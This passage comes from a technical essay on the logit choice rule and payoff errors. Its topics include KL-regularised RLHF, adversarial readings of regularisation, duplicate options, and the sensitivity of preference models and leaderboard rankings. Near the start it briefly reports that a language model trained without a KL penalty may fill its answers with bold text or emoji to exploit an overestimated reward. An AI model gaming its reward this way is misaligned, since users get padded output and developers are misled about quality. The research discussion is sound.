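The agent also has to try a wide enough range of actions. Zhao and colleagues describe this with a coverage coefficient D. For any two candidate reward functions, one can divide their squared disagreement about one action in one context by their average squared disagreement under the reference distribution. D² is the largest value this ratio can take. Ignoring constants and the logarithmic factor, their method needs λ²D² or λ/τ rounds, whichever is larger. With λ = 10 and D² = 100, coverage alone requires 10,000 rounds, and the target accuracy τ matters only when it is below 0.001. The theorem also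 assumes that the correct reward function is among the candidates, so it does not cover systematic errors that every candidate shares.

Their main application is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training language models. People rate or compare responses, and developers train a reward model to estimate those judgments. They then train the language model to maximise the estimated reward minus a KL penalty for departing from its earlier behaviour. Zhao and colleagues warn that without the penalty, the model may fill its answers with bold text or emoji because the estimated reward for them is too high.

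In *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, Cho and Sun (2026) deliberately add errors to the reward model. They train it with enough noise to make it differentially private, which protects the people whose prompts and preferences are in the training data. They then derive the logit rule from the noisy rewards. This second step uses only the private reward model, so it reveals nothing more about those people. Cho and Sun prove that the noise adds one term to the regularised loss, separate from the loss due to limited data. In an experiment with Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model, their method outperformed existing private methods at every privacy level they tried.

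Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, base a training method on the loss. They subtract (1/λ)log(p_i/q_i) from each response's reward, where p_i is the model's probability of giving that response and q_i is the reference probability. Under the logit rule, this adjusted reward is the same for every response to a prompt, so they train the model to reduce differences between the adjusted rewards. If the responses come from the model being trained, the paper's measure of these differences, averaged over all possible responses, exactly equals the regularised loss.

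### An adversary who changes the payoffs

The adjusted rewards also have a meaning in game theory. Suppose the agent fixes its choice probabilities p, and before it draws an option, an adversary lowers the payoff of each option i by d_i. A negative d_i raises the payoff. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, use convex duality, which rewrites a convex penalty as the result of a second optimisation, to find which changes the adversary can make:

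Σ_i q_i exp(λd_i) ≤ 1.

We can verify the result directly. Because the logarithm is concave, Σ_i p_i log(x_i) is at most log Σ_i p_i x_i for any positive numbers x_i. Putting x_i = (q_i/p_i)exp(λd_i) gives

λ Σ_i p_i d_i − KL(p‖q) ≤ log Σ_i q_i exp(λd_i) ≤ 0.

The adversary therefore cannot lower the expected payoff by more than (1/λ)KL(p‖q). It achieves this reduction by setting d_i = (1/λ)log(p_i/q_i), which makes q_i exp(λd_i) equal to p_i, so the constraint holds with equality. The agent's worst-case expected payoff is its expected payoff minus (1/λ)KL(p‖q), which is the regularised payoff. The logit rule maximises this payoff, so it is the best reply to this adversary.

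For the commuter with payoffs of 2 and 1, λ = 1 and a uniform reference distribution, the adversary lowers the train's payoff by 0.38 and raises the bus's by 0.62. Both are then worth 1.62, so she cannot do worse than that on average. If she always took the train, the adversary could lower its payoff by almost 0.69, leaving her with 1.31.

A lower λ protects against larger errors, because the logit rule remains the best reply even when the adversary can make larger changes. With two options that are equally likely under the reference distribution, the adversary can lower one payoff by up to 0.07 when λ is 10 and by up to 6.9 when λ is 0.1. But lowering λ from 10 to 0.1 also reduces the payoff that the commuter can count on, from 1.93 to 1.51. Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated agent that moves around a grid, earning 5 for reaching a reward and losing 1 for stepping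 in water. With a low λ, the agent can withstand large reductions in the reward for moving towards the goal, but its regularised payoff is lower. With a high λ, it follows an almost fixed path and has little protection. The simulation does not test the theory, because the changes in reward are the ones the theory predicts.

The adversary can lower some payoffs only by raising others. Lowering the train's payoff by 0.2 and leaving the bus's unchanged violates this constraint at every λ, yet analysts often make errors like this. The guarantee still holds in a weaker form, because subtracting a suitable constant from every d_i satisfies the constraint and reduces the guaranteed payoff by that constant. For the commuter with λ = 1, the constant is 0.105, so she is still guaranteed 1.515.

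Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, reach a similar conclusion for a person who is uncertain about her own payoffs. Each option gives her a known payoff plus an unknown shock z. She imagines that a malevolent Nature picks the shocks to minimise her expected payoff, but incurs a penalty that is larger for lower shocks. In the logit case, the penalty for a shock of z is (1/λ)exp(−λz). Setting the derivative to zero gives Nature's best shock for an option chosen with probability p, −(1/λ)log(p), which grows without limit as p goes to zero. If she almost never took the bus, Nature would make its payoff very high. Fudenberg and colleagues also suggest reading this as a wish to avoid regret about the options she passed up.

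The same equivalence holds for a broad class of random choice rules, all of which maximise expected payoff minus a convex cost of each probability. Each rule is a best reply to a Nature with a corresponding cost of changing payoffs. The argument therefore gives a reason to randomise, but it supports the logit formula only if errors become unlikely or costly in the way the exponential describes.

### Regularised payoff and plain payoff

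The regularised payoff treats moving away from the reference distribution as a real cost. A critic who counts only the payoffs that the agent receives will find more damage. To first order, a payoff error changes p_i by λp_i(e_i − ē). Multiplying by u_i and adding up over the options gives

change in expected payoff ≈ λ Cov_p(u, e),

where Cov_p is the covariance of the true payoffs and the errors, weighted by the choice probabilities. The commuter who overrates the bus by 0.2 loses 0.041 in expected payoff, ten times her loss in regularised payoff, and halving the error only halves this loss roughly.

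One reply is that the first-order effect of an error can raise or lower her expected payoff. If she underrates the bus by 0.2, her expected payoff rises by 0.037 because she takes the train more often. If she is equally likely to overrate or underrate the bus by 0.2, she loses only 0.0018 on average. An error with mean zero that is unrelated to the payoffs therefore does little damage on this measure too. The serious losses come from errors that consistently favour the worse options, as when a survey leaves out crowding on the bus.

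Defenders can also argue that the regularised payoff is sometimes the right measure. If departing from a habit takes effort, or if the reference distribution reflects experience that the estimated payoffs leave out, the KL term represents something real. How much weight it deserves depends on how far we trust the estimates. Zhang and Zhang's rewards come from automatic checks of answers to mathematical problems, which should contain few errors. Keeping the reference distribution fixed throughout training gave an average score of 32.96 on five benchmarks, while resetting it to the current model at intervals gave 46.58, so with accurate rewards the fixed distribution apparently did much more harm than good. They prove that T exact rounds of training with resets are equivalent to one round with λ multiplied by T, which means that the resets weaken the penalty.

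### Picking the best estimate

If an agent always picks the option with the highest estimated payoff, a small change in the estimates can switch its choice entirely, but the resulting loss is also limited. Errors can reverse the order of two options only if their true payoffs differ by at most Δ, so the agent loses at most Δ. If the agent instead applies the logit rule to the same estimates, the limit is Δ + log(n)/λ, because it would sometimes choose worse options even if the estimates were perfect.

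For a choice between two options, the table shows how far the expected payoff falls below the better option's payoff. The error of 0.2 always favours the worse option.

| Rule | Gap 0.1, correct estimates | Gap 0.1, error of 0.2 | Gap 1, correct estimates | Gap 1, error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| Logit, λ = 10 | 0.027 | 0.073 | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
| Logit, λ = 1 | 0.048 | 0.052 | 0.269 | 0.310 |

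With a gap of 0.1, the error increases the shortfall of the logit rule with λ = 1 by only 0.005, because the rule does almost as badly with correct estimates as with wrong ones. With a gap of 1, the same rule has a shortfall of 0.269, although the error would not have affected the best-estimate rule at all. When there are two options, the logit rule earns more than the best-estimate rule only if the estimates rank the options wrongly. If the estimates rank them correctly more often than wrongly, and the gaps are about as large in both cases, the best-estimate rule earns more on average.

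This objection is strong if damage means the chooser's lost payoff, which is what the critics measure. The defenders measure changes in behaviour, and reply that these can matter to other people. Each of the 100,000 commuters who wrongly switches to the bus loses only 0.01, but the railway loses all its passengers. The bidder who lies about what a song is worth costs the seller little, yet he gains half the price. The size of the change in probabilities also matters to an analyst who predicts behaviour, or an organisation that has promised its customers privacy, and on that measure the logit rule clearly does better near a tie.

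### Whether randomising can help a single choice

The expected payoff of a random choice is an average of the options' expected payoffs, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. This holds however uncertain the payoffs are, if the chooser can assign probabilities to the possible errors. If she thinks her estimate of the train's payoff may be 0.5 too high, she should adjust the estimate for that possibility and then choose the option with the highest expected payoff.

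Adversarial arguments avoid this conclusion by using the worst case over a set of possible payoffs instead of the expected payoff under settled beliefs. That measure suits a chooser who cannot say how likely the errors are, or who faces an actual opponent. Even then, randomising protects her only if the adversary must set the payoffs before she draws an option. An adversary who can wait for the draw can lower the payoff of whatever she picked.

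Some people seem to want to randomise. Fudenberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people deliberately chose different options from two copies of the same menu, offered at the same time, and similar behaviour among applicants to German universities. In one experiment, 29% of subjects chose to settle a decision with a costly coin flip. These findings are consistent with people randomising because they are uncertain about payoffs, but they do not establish that motive or show that randomising protects anyone.

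The case for randomising is stronger when choices repeat. A rule is Hannan consistent if, in the long run, it earns at least as much on average as the best single option would have earned. Fudenberg and colleagues note that no deterministic rule can meet this standard. With two options, an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice and make the chosen option worth 0 and the other worth 1. After n rounds the rule has earned nothing, while one of the options would have earned at least n/2, because their payoffs add up to n. Random choice removes this weakness because the opponent can no longer predict which option will be chosen. However, many random rules are Hannan consistent, not only those that use the exponential formula.

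## The view that exponentiation spreads and distorts payoff errors

A continuous rule limits how far one small payoff error can move a choice probability. The case against the logit rule starts from two other features. The rule is curved, so errors that cancel out in the payoffs do not cancel out in the probabilities. It also divides by a sum over every listed option, so its predictions depend on how the analyst draws up the list. The curvature causes further trouble when an analyst infers payoffs from choices.

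### Random errors pull probabilities towards one half

Suppose the commuter has a precision of λ = 2 and still values the train at 2 and the bus at 1. The log-odds of the train are 2, so she takes it with probability 88.1%. Now suppose she estimates the difference between the payoffs again each morning, and her error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s = 1. If she overestimates the difference by 1, the log-odds rise to 4 and the probability rises to 98.2%. An underestimate of 1 lowers the log-odds to 0 and the probability to 50%. The first error adds 10 percentage points and the second subtracts 38, so the average probability over these two mornings is 74.1%.

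The function that turns log-odds x into a probability is σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). Its second derivative is σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), which is negative when the probability is above one half and positive when it is below. A random error therefore lowers probabilities above one half and raises those below it. Daunizeau (2017), in *Semi-analytical approximations to statistical moments of sigmoid and softmax mappings*, expands the function to second order, which gives

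average of p′ − p ≈ (λ²s²/2) p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

If λ = 1 and the commuter is equally likely to overrate or underrate the bus by 0.2, this is −0.0018, which is why such errors do her so little harm. At λs = 2 the formula gives an average probability of 72.1%, but the correct figure is 77.5%. Daunizeau warns that the expansion becomes unreliable when the variance is large and can even produce a probability above 1.

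A better approximation replaces σ(x) with Φ(cx), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. At x = 0 the two curves have slopes of 1/4 and c/√(2π), which are equal if c = √(π/8). Let Z be the error divided by its standard deviation. The average of Φ(c(x + λsZ)) is the probability that a second standard normal variable W falls below c(x + λsZ), or equivalently that W − cλsZ falls below cx. The variable W − cλsZ is normal with variance 1 + πλ²s²/8, so the average is Φ(cx/√(1 + πλ²s²/8)). Changing Φ back to σ gives

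average probability ≈ σ(x / √(1 + πλ²s²/8)).

For the commuter, this divides the log-odds by 1.60, from 2 to 1.25, and lowers the probability from 88.1% to 77.7%. *Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (2025) contains this derivation and credits the approximation to Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen (1990) and MacKay (1992). *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* (2020) notes that some researchers use 3/π² instead of π/8. That value comes from treating the error as another random shock and adding its variance to the variance the logit rule already implies.

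Daunizeau fits a constant of 0.368 to simulations and reports an error below 2% over a wide range of cases. Very small probabilities are an exception. When an option is unlikely to be chosen, a normal error multiplies its average weight by exp(λ²s²/2), which is 7.4 when λs = 2. An option with a true probability of 0.01% then has an average probability of 0.07%, but dividing its log-odds by 1.60 gives 0.32%.

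The error has roughly the same effect as reducing precision from λ to λ/√(1 + πλ²s²/8). However high λ is, the reduced precision stays below about 1.6/s. Even a commuter who always picks the option with the higher estimate takes the train on only 84.1% of mornings, because on the others her error favours the bus by more than the true gap.

An analyst faces the same problem when the commuters know their payoffs and he does not. Suppose he studies a thousand towns where the train is worth 1 more than the bus to everyone, λ is 2, and he estimates the gap separately in each town with a standard deviation of 1. His estimates of the gap are right on average, but his forecasts of train use are too low by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Adding more towns doesn't reduce this bias, but collecting more data in each town does because it lowers the standard deviation of his estimates.

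### Options with noisier estimates

When there are three or more options, random errors also favour the options with the least reliable estimates. Suppose the errors are independent with mean zero, and the error in option i's payoff has variance s_i². The second derivative of p_i with respect to its own payoff is λ²p_i(1 − p_i)(1 − 2p_i), and with respect to another option's payoff it is −λ²p_i p_j(1 − 2p_j). Daunizeau derives both as entries of a single matrix. Multiplying each derivative by half the variance of the corresponding error and adding up gives

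average of p′_i − p_i ≈ (λ²/2) p_i(c_i − c̄), where c_i = s_i²(1 − 2p_i) and c̄ = Σ_j p_j c_j.

This has the same form as the first-order effect of a known error, λp_i(e_i − ē), with λc_i/2 in place of e_i. Random noise in an option's estimate therefore has the same effect as adding (λ/2)s_i²(1 − 2p_i) to its payoff. Osawa (2026), in *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, obtains the same correction for players who estimate payoffs from a small sample and calls it a variance premium.

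The bonus arises because the exponential is convex, so an overestimate raises an option's weight by more than an equal underestimate lowers it. The bonus is negative for an option with more than half the probability (there can be at most one), because an underestimate lowers that option's probability by more than an equal overestimate raises it.

Suppose the commuter chooses among three routes that are equally good, with λ = 1. She knows two of them well, but the third is new, and her estimate of its payoff has a standard deviation of 1. Then c_i is 1/3 for the new route and 0 for the others, and c̄ is 1/9. The formula adds 1/27 to the new route's correct share of 33.3%, raising it to 37.0%. Numerical integration gives 36.0%, so the expansion somewhat overstates the effect.

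The usual approximations for many options do not capture this effect. Daunizeau and *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation* both compute the average probability for each pair of options and then combine the pairs. In the example every pair is tied, so every pairwise average is one half and the combined probability of each option is one third. Lowering λ in the forecast cannot reproduce the effect either, because the logit rule gives options with equal payoffs equal probabilities at every λ.

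Always picking the option with the best estimate favours noisy estimates more than the exponential does. A commuter who did so would take the new route whenever her error was positive, which is half the time, however many equally good familiar routes she had. With 99 familiar routes, the correct figure is 1% of days, and under the logit rule with λ = 1 she would take the new route on 1.6%.

### Counting an option twice

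If an analyst lists the same option k times, the copies have a combined weight of k exp(λu), which equals exp(λ(u + ln k/λ)), so the duplication has the same effect as overrating the option's payoff by ln k/λ. Leaving an option out has the same effect as underrating its payoff without limit.

Economists usually illustrate Debreu's objection to Luce's axiom with buses. A commuter is indifferent between driving and taking a red bus, so she does each half the time. The company then paints half of its buses blue. She doesn't care about the colour, so she should still drive half the time and take each kind of bus a quarter of the time. But the logit rule gives each of the three equally good options a probability of one third, so the forecast for buses rises from one half to two thirds. The rule can't keep the forecast for driving at one half, because the odds of driving against taking a red bus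 would have to change from 1:1 to 2:1, and Luce's axiom requires them to stay the same.

If the commuter values the train at 2 and the bus at 1, with λ = 1, listing the bus twice lowers the forecast for the train from 73.1% to 57.6%. Adding a bicycle that she values as much as the bus would have the same effect, because the rule counts the second listing of the bus as a separate alternative.

Transport researchers responded by grouping similar options, as Moshe Ben-Akiva did in 1973. The chooser first picks a group, such as car or bus, and then an option within it. Faruk Gul and colleagues later proposed a more general attribute rule. The chooser picks an attribute with probability proportional to its desirability, and then an option that has that attribute.

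The problem is more serious in robotics, where the options are often paths through space. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, point out that such paths form a continuum in which some have many near neighbours and others few. If four equally good paths lead around an obstacle, one to the left and three similar ones to the right, the logit rule predicts that a person will go left only a quarter of the time.

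They tested this on 77 people recruited online, after excluding three who failed an attention check. One group saw a left path, a right path and a clearly worse path through the obstacle, and 47.5% of them went left. The other group saw the same picture with two more right paths of the same length and number of turns. The logit rule predicts that 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. The difference was statistically significant, although this group had only 37 people.

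Bobu and colleagues propose dividing each path's weight by a measure of how many similar paths there are. This amounts to a logit rule whose reference distribution gives crowded regions less weight per path. It predicts that 47.5% of each group in the experiment will go left. The result of 41% is statistically consistent with this, but the sample is too small to show that adding similar paths has no effect. Both models also predict that people who go right will divide equally among the three paths there, but people somewhat preferred one of them.

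A wrong list also affects what a robot learns from people. Under the logit rule, a demonstration from a crowded region counts as weak evidence, because many alternatives would have been about as good, and one from a sparse region counts as strong evidence. Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a robot arm and then inferred their goals using different random samples of alternative paths. When the samples were small, inferences from a single demonstration varied less between samples under their rule than under the logit rule on two of the three tasks. When they combined all 12 demonstrations, inferences varied less under the logit rule. They suggest that demonstrations from sparse regions dominate the combined logit inference, which makes it stable but not necessarily correct.

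A mistaken list of options can do more damage than near-duplicates do. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies robots that are wrong about which options a person had. Suppose a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has sold out of everything she prefers. A robot that believes the shop was fully stocked will conclude that peanuts are her favourite. Some mistakes about the options are much more harmful than others. In the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst, by her true preferences, of the options the robot thinks she had, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants.

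In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) find a similar weakness in the reward models used to train language models. Developers usually choose the payoffs that make the observed comparisons of answers most probable. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the fitted payoffs reproduce each answer's average win rate against all the answers in the dataset, apart from a correction for regularisation. That average depends on which answers the dataset contains.

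For example, suppose people prefer answer A to answer B half the time, A to C 90% of the time and B to C 60% of the time. This can happen when people disagree, although no single logit chooser would behave this way. Fitted to these three comparisons without regularisation, the logit rule predicts that A beats B 61% of the time. If the dataset contains nine near-identical versions of C, the prediction rises to 79%, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed.

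The problem disappears if everyone has the same payoffs and the data are plentiful, because the estimates then converge on those payoffs whatever else is in the dataset. For cases where people's payoffs differ, Procaccia and colleagues give less weight to answers that have many near neighbours, and prove that adding a near-duplicate then barely changes the fitted payoffs. In a case study, they used language models to compare answers to a single prompt, and near-duplicates affected the standard method much more than the weighted one.

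### Payoffs inferred from near-certain choices

When an analyst infers payoffs from choices, the logit rule magnifies errors in the choice frequencies, most of all when those frequencies are near 0 or 1. If someone chooses A over B with frequency p, the payoff difference multiplied by λ is log(p/(1 − p)). A small error in p changes this value by about the error divided by p(1 − p), which multiplies the error by 4 at p = 0.5, about 100 at p = 0.99 and about 1,000 at p = 0.999. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) uses this relation to explain why standard guarantees for learning from comparisons require an amount of data that grows exponentially with the largest payoff, R_max.

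Suppose A and C each beat B 99% of the time, and nobody has compared A with C. The log-odds of A against B are 4.6 and those of B against C are −4.6. They add up to 0, so the logit rule predicts that A beats C half the time. If A beats B 99.9% of the time instead, the log-odds of A against B are 6.9, the sum is 2.3, and the prediction is 91%, so a change of 0.9 percentage points in one frequency moves the prediction by 41 points.

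Xu and Kankanhalli (2024) prove in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* that this sensitivity has no upper limit. Their theorem covers any rule in which the probability of preferring one option to another is a smooth, strictly increasing function g of the payoff difference, where g runs from 0 to 1 and treats the two options symmetrically. Let x be the payoff difference between A and B, and y the difference between B and C. The prediction for A against C is g(x + y). When x changes and y is fixed, this prediction changes g′(x + y)/g′(x) times as fast as the frequency of A over B. Because g never rises above 1, it must flatten, so g′(x) tends to zero as x grows. If y offsets most of x, then x + y stays where g is steep, and the ratio can grow without limit.

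The theorem weakens the claim that the exponential in particular is at fault, because the probit rule, which uses normal shocks, meets the same conditions. In the example above, the prediction for A against C moves from 50% to 78% under the probit rule, a smaller change than under the logit rule but still a large one.

Xu and Kankanhalli calculate that, under the logit rule, if the frequencies of A over B and B over C were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a change in the first would be magnified more than twofold in 7.4% of cases and more than tenfold in 0.3%. Real preferences need not be spread evenly. They also apply two publicly available reward models to 8,552 pairs of answers and convert the scores into probabilities with the logit rule. The probability of preferring the answer that people had chosen was below 10% or at least 90% for 57% of the pairs under one reward model but only 18%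 under the other, so the risk of magnified errors depends heavily on the model.

Their main experiment tests whether the effect still appears in a trained language model. They made up datasets of preferences among dogs, cats and birds, in which the first animal was preferred to the second in 99% of comparisons. They varied how often the second was preferred to the third from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and never compared the first with the third. They trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on each dataset using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They then asked each model 200 times to choose between the first and third animals.

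The models' preference for the first animal over the third jumped from near 0 to near 1 after comparatively small changes in the training data. A second model, Zephyr-7B-alpha, showed similar jumps. When the first animal beat the second in only half the comparisons, the preferences changed more gradually. This supports the general claim that strong preferences make trained models more sensitive, but the results fit the formula only loosely. Under the logit rule, the first animal's chance of beating the third should rise from 0% to 84% as the second's chance of beating the third rises from 0% to 5%, and then increase slowly. Xu and Kankanhalli acknowledge that some of the jumps occurred outside the regions their theory identifies, and suggest that existing biases in the models and difficulties in training may be the reasons.

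Near-certain choices also give little information about payoffs. With n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). For 1,000 comparisons, this is 0.06 at p = 0.5 and 0.32 at p = 0.99, so equal precision would take 25 times as many comparisons at p = 0.99.

Rankings can be fragile for the opposite reason, when two options are almost tied. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by fitting the logit rule to users' votes between two answers. They found that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes changed which model came first. A ranking jumps when one estimated payoff overtakes another, but logit probabilities change smoothly, so the predicted chance that one of two nearly tied models beats the other would hardly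 have changed.

### Lowering the precision

Defenders of the logit rule can reply that a user worried about these distortions can choose a lower λ. The table compares λ = 2 with λ = 1 for the same payoffs. In each cell, the first figure is correct and the second includes the error.

| Error | Predicted probability | λ = 2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random error with standard deviation 1 in a payoff gap of 1 | Better option | 88.1% → 77.5% | 73.1% → 69.7% |
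| Random error with standard deviation 1 in one of three equal payoffs | Option with the error | 33.3% → 39.6% | 33.3% → 36.0% |
| Worse of two options listed twice, with a payoff gap of 1 | Better option | 88.1% → 78.7% | 73.1% → 57.6% |
| A and C both worth 2.3 more than B, and the frequency of A over B overstated by 0.9 points | A over C | 50% → 91% | 50% → 53% |

The reply is right about random errors and near-certain choices, whose effects shrink quickly as λ falls, but not about duplicates. Listing an option twice shifts the log-odds by ln 2 at every λ, and the resulting change in probability is largest when the options are close to equally likely. In the table, lowering λ increases the distortion from 9 to 15 percentage points. At λ = 0, the forecast depends only on the list. Correcting the list, or dividing an option's reference weight among its copies, fixes the problem.

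An agent that acts on estimates with random errors gets closer to the correct logit probabilities by lowering λ, but only because those probabilities themselves move towards one half. In the table's first row, the agent picks the better option 77.5% of the time at λ = 2 and 69.7% at λ = 1. With two options and a normal error of mean zero, the chance of picking the better one always rises with λ, so an agent that wants the highest payoff gains nothing from lowering it.

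The uncertainty in an analyst's own estimates is a better reason for him to lower λ in his forecasts. Suppose the commuters know their payoffs and have λ = 2, and he estimates the payoff gap in a town to be 2, with a standard error of 1. Putting the estimate straight into the rule gives a probability of 98.2% for the train. But the true gap could be 1 or 3, and if he has no other information about it, averaging over the possibilities gives about 93%. Dividing the estimated log-odds by √(1 + πλ²s²/8) gives nearly the same result. Machine-learning researchers use this approximation to stop a classifier from being too confident when its scores are uncertain.

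The adjustment works because a single number, s, describes the uncertainty about the only payoff difference. When some options have much noisier estimates than others, lowering λ for all of them is a poor substitute for improving the noisy estimates. The commuter with a new route could try it a few more times, or move her estimate of its payoff towards the average of similar routes. Either would reduce the excess without making her choose more randomly among the routes she knows.

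When choices are nearly certain, an analyst can fit smaller payoff differences than the data suggest, though he cannot make people less decisive. Xu and Kankanhalli describe this as a trade-off, because the fitted model is more stable but understates strong preferences. If he halves the fitted payoffs in the example with A, B and C, the overstated frequency moves the prediction for A against C to 76% instead of 91%, but the model also predicts that people choose C over B only 91% of the time, when the data show 99%.

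Changing which options people compare can avoid this trade-off. If the analyst finds an option D with a payoff halfway between those of A and B, A beats D about 91% of the time, and D beats B equally often. Dividing 1,000 comparisons equally between these two pairs reduces the standard error of the log-odds of A against B from 0.32 to 0.22. The analyst could also have people compare A with C directly. A hundred comparisons would give A's win rate against C with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, without the need to infer it from two near-certain choices.

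## The view that the noise parameter already allows for payoff error

Lowering λ by hand requires some idea of how large the payoff errors are. Econometricians usually fit λ to observed choices instead, and in their view this accounts for the errors automatically. The random shock in McFadden's model represents everything about the payoffs that the analyst does not observe. If the analyst measures the payoffs badly, the shock includes more of what drives people's choices, and the fitted λ falls.

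Suppose commuters have a precision λ of 1 and value the train at 1 more than the bus on average. The gap is 3 for the half who live near the station and −1 for the other half. The first group takes the train 95.3% of the time and the second 26.9%, so the overall share is 61.1%. An analyst who knows only the average gap and sets λ to 1 will forecast 73.1%. If he fits λ to the overall share instead, he gets 0.45, and his forecast is right on average.

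The lower λ also helps him predict the effect of a change. If the train became slightly more attractive to everyone, its share would rise at a rate of 12.1 percentage points per unit of payoff. He would predict 19.7 points with λ = 1, and he predicts 10.7 with λ = 0.45.

### What a fitted precision measures

Analysts usually fit λ by maximum likelihood, the value that makes the observed choices most probable. The log-probability of choosing option i is λu_i − log Σ_j exp(λu_j). Its derivative with respect to λ is u_i − Σ_j p_j u_j, the estimated payoff of the chosen option minus the average the rule predicts. At the fitted λ, these differences sum to zero over all the observed choices. The options people chose therefore have the same average estimated payoff as the rule predicts, however wrong the estimates are.

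If the analyst also estimates how much weight people give to each attribute, the same condition holds for every attribute. For example, the average travel time of the predicted choices equals that of the actual choices. If the model includes a constant for each option, the predicted share of each option equals its share in the data.

Fitted precision thus measures how well the estimated payoffs explain the choices. It is 0 when the options people choose have estimated payoffs no better, on average, than those of a random pick from the menu. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that if every observed choice is the option with the highest estimated payoff, the likelihood keeps rising with λ, so no finite value of λ maximizes it.

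A low λ does not show why the payoffs explain so little of a person's choices. Someone who dislikes gambles with unknown odds may look like someone with pessimistic beliefs or someone with a low λ, and Helzner notes that his model cannot distinguish either of these from plain noise.

Analysts can estimate only the product of λ and the payoffs from choices, so they usually set λ to 1. This fixes the variance of the difference between two shocks at π²/3, or about 3.29. Poor measurement then lowers the estimated attribute weights instead of lowering λ.

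### Omitted variables

*Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, published in 1979, examines what happens when an analyst uses the wrong set of variables. If the analyst includes unnecessary variables, the other weights still converge on their correct values with enough data. Leaving out a relevant variable can change the other weights, both because it may be correlated with the variables that remain and because its variation becomes part of the random shock.

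Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, works through the second effect, building on a 1985 derivation by Yatchew and Griliches. Suppose the payoff gap between two options is β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ plus a shock with variance C² = π²/3, and X₁ and X₂ are uncorrelated. If the analyst leaves out X₂, the variance of the unexplained part rises to C² + β₂²var(X₂). The fit scales everything down until this variance is C² again, so the estimated weight of X₁ becomes

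β₁ / √(1 + β₂²var(X₂)/C²).

This approximates the same average as the earlier attenuation formula, which has π/8 in place of 1/C².

Cramer simulated samples of 3,000 choices in which X₁, X₂ and the shock all had the same variance and both weights were 1. The formula predicts that leaving out X₂ will reduce the weight of X₁ to about 0.7. Over 100 samples, the average estimate fell from 1.000 to 0.664. Cramer attributes the further drop to the shape of the new shock, which is a sum of a logistic and a normal variable and no longer fits the logit assumption. (The version with π/8 gives 0.66.)

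He also calculated the average effect of X₁, which is the rate at which the predicted share would change if X₁ rose slightly for everyone. It was 0.129 whether or not the model included X₂. With five other distributions of X₂, some of them skewed, the weight fell to between 0.61 and 0.70, but the average effect changed by less than 0.5 per cent.

The average effect barely moves because two changes offset each other. A smaller weight makes each probability less sensitive to X₁, but it also moves the probabilities towards one half, where they are most sensitive. More fundamentally, a model without X₂ describes the choice probability at each value of X₁, averaged over X₂. The slope of this averaged probability equals the average of the slopes at each value of X₂, so a curve that fits the averaged probabilities closely will usually have nearly the right slope. Jeffrey Wooldridge proved in 2002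 that the match is exact for the probit rule when X₂ is normal, because averaging a normal curve over a normal variable gives another normal curve. Cramer's evidence for the logit rule comes only from simulations.

The exact shape of the noise also mattered little. When Cramer kept both variables but replaced the logistic shock with one that took only two values, the estimated weight fell to 0.835 and the average effect fell from 0.128 to 0.121. Less extreme shapes changed the weight by less than 5%.

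None of this covers an omitted variable that is correlated with an included one. Suppose commuters give speed a weight of 1 and crowding a weight of −1, and each extra unit of speed comes with half a unit more crowding. If the analyst leaves out crowding, speed will appear to have a weight of about 0.5, even before the shrinkage. His forecasts will still be right on average for lines like those in his data. But if the company speeds up a line without making it more crowded, he will underestimate the gain in passengers. Changing λ to correct this would distort his forecasts for every other attribute.

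### Guarding against errors in the data

An analyst who expects errors in his data may also protect his estimates against them, which again makes the weights smaller. In *Robust Binary and Multinomial Logit Models for Classification with Data Uncertainties*, Mo, Zheng and colleagues (2024) choose the weights that give the highest likelihood in the worst case, assuming that the error in each person's recorded attributes has a length of at most ρ. With two options, the log-odds of the chosen option are β·x, where β is the list of weights and x lists the differences between the options' attributes. The worst error is in the opposite direction to β and lowers the log-odds by ρ times the length of β. This penalises large weights, so the estimates shrink towards zero as ρ grows.

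A second version assumes that up to Γ of the recorded choices are wrong. In the worst case, these are the choices the model predicted most confidently, so this assumption penalizes confident models most. Mo and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the prediction error when new data contain mistakes. The limit is the error that would occur with clean data plus a term proportional to the size of the weights.

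They tested the method on surveys of travellers in Singapore, who chose between walking and taking a bus, and in Switzerland, who chose between a train, a car and a proposed underground maglev. They simulated the test choices with a logit model, then altered the attributes by up to 30% of their average values and replaced 10% of the choices at random. Protection at ρ = 0.1 raised accuracy from 87.9% to 89.0% in Singapore and from 54.0% to 56.5% in Switzerland. Greater protection, at ρ = 0.2, reduced accuracy in Switzerland to 51.9%, which was lower than with no protection.

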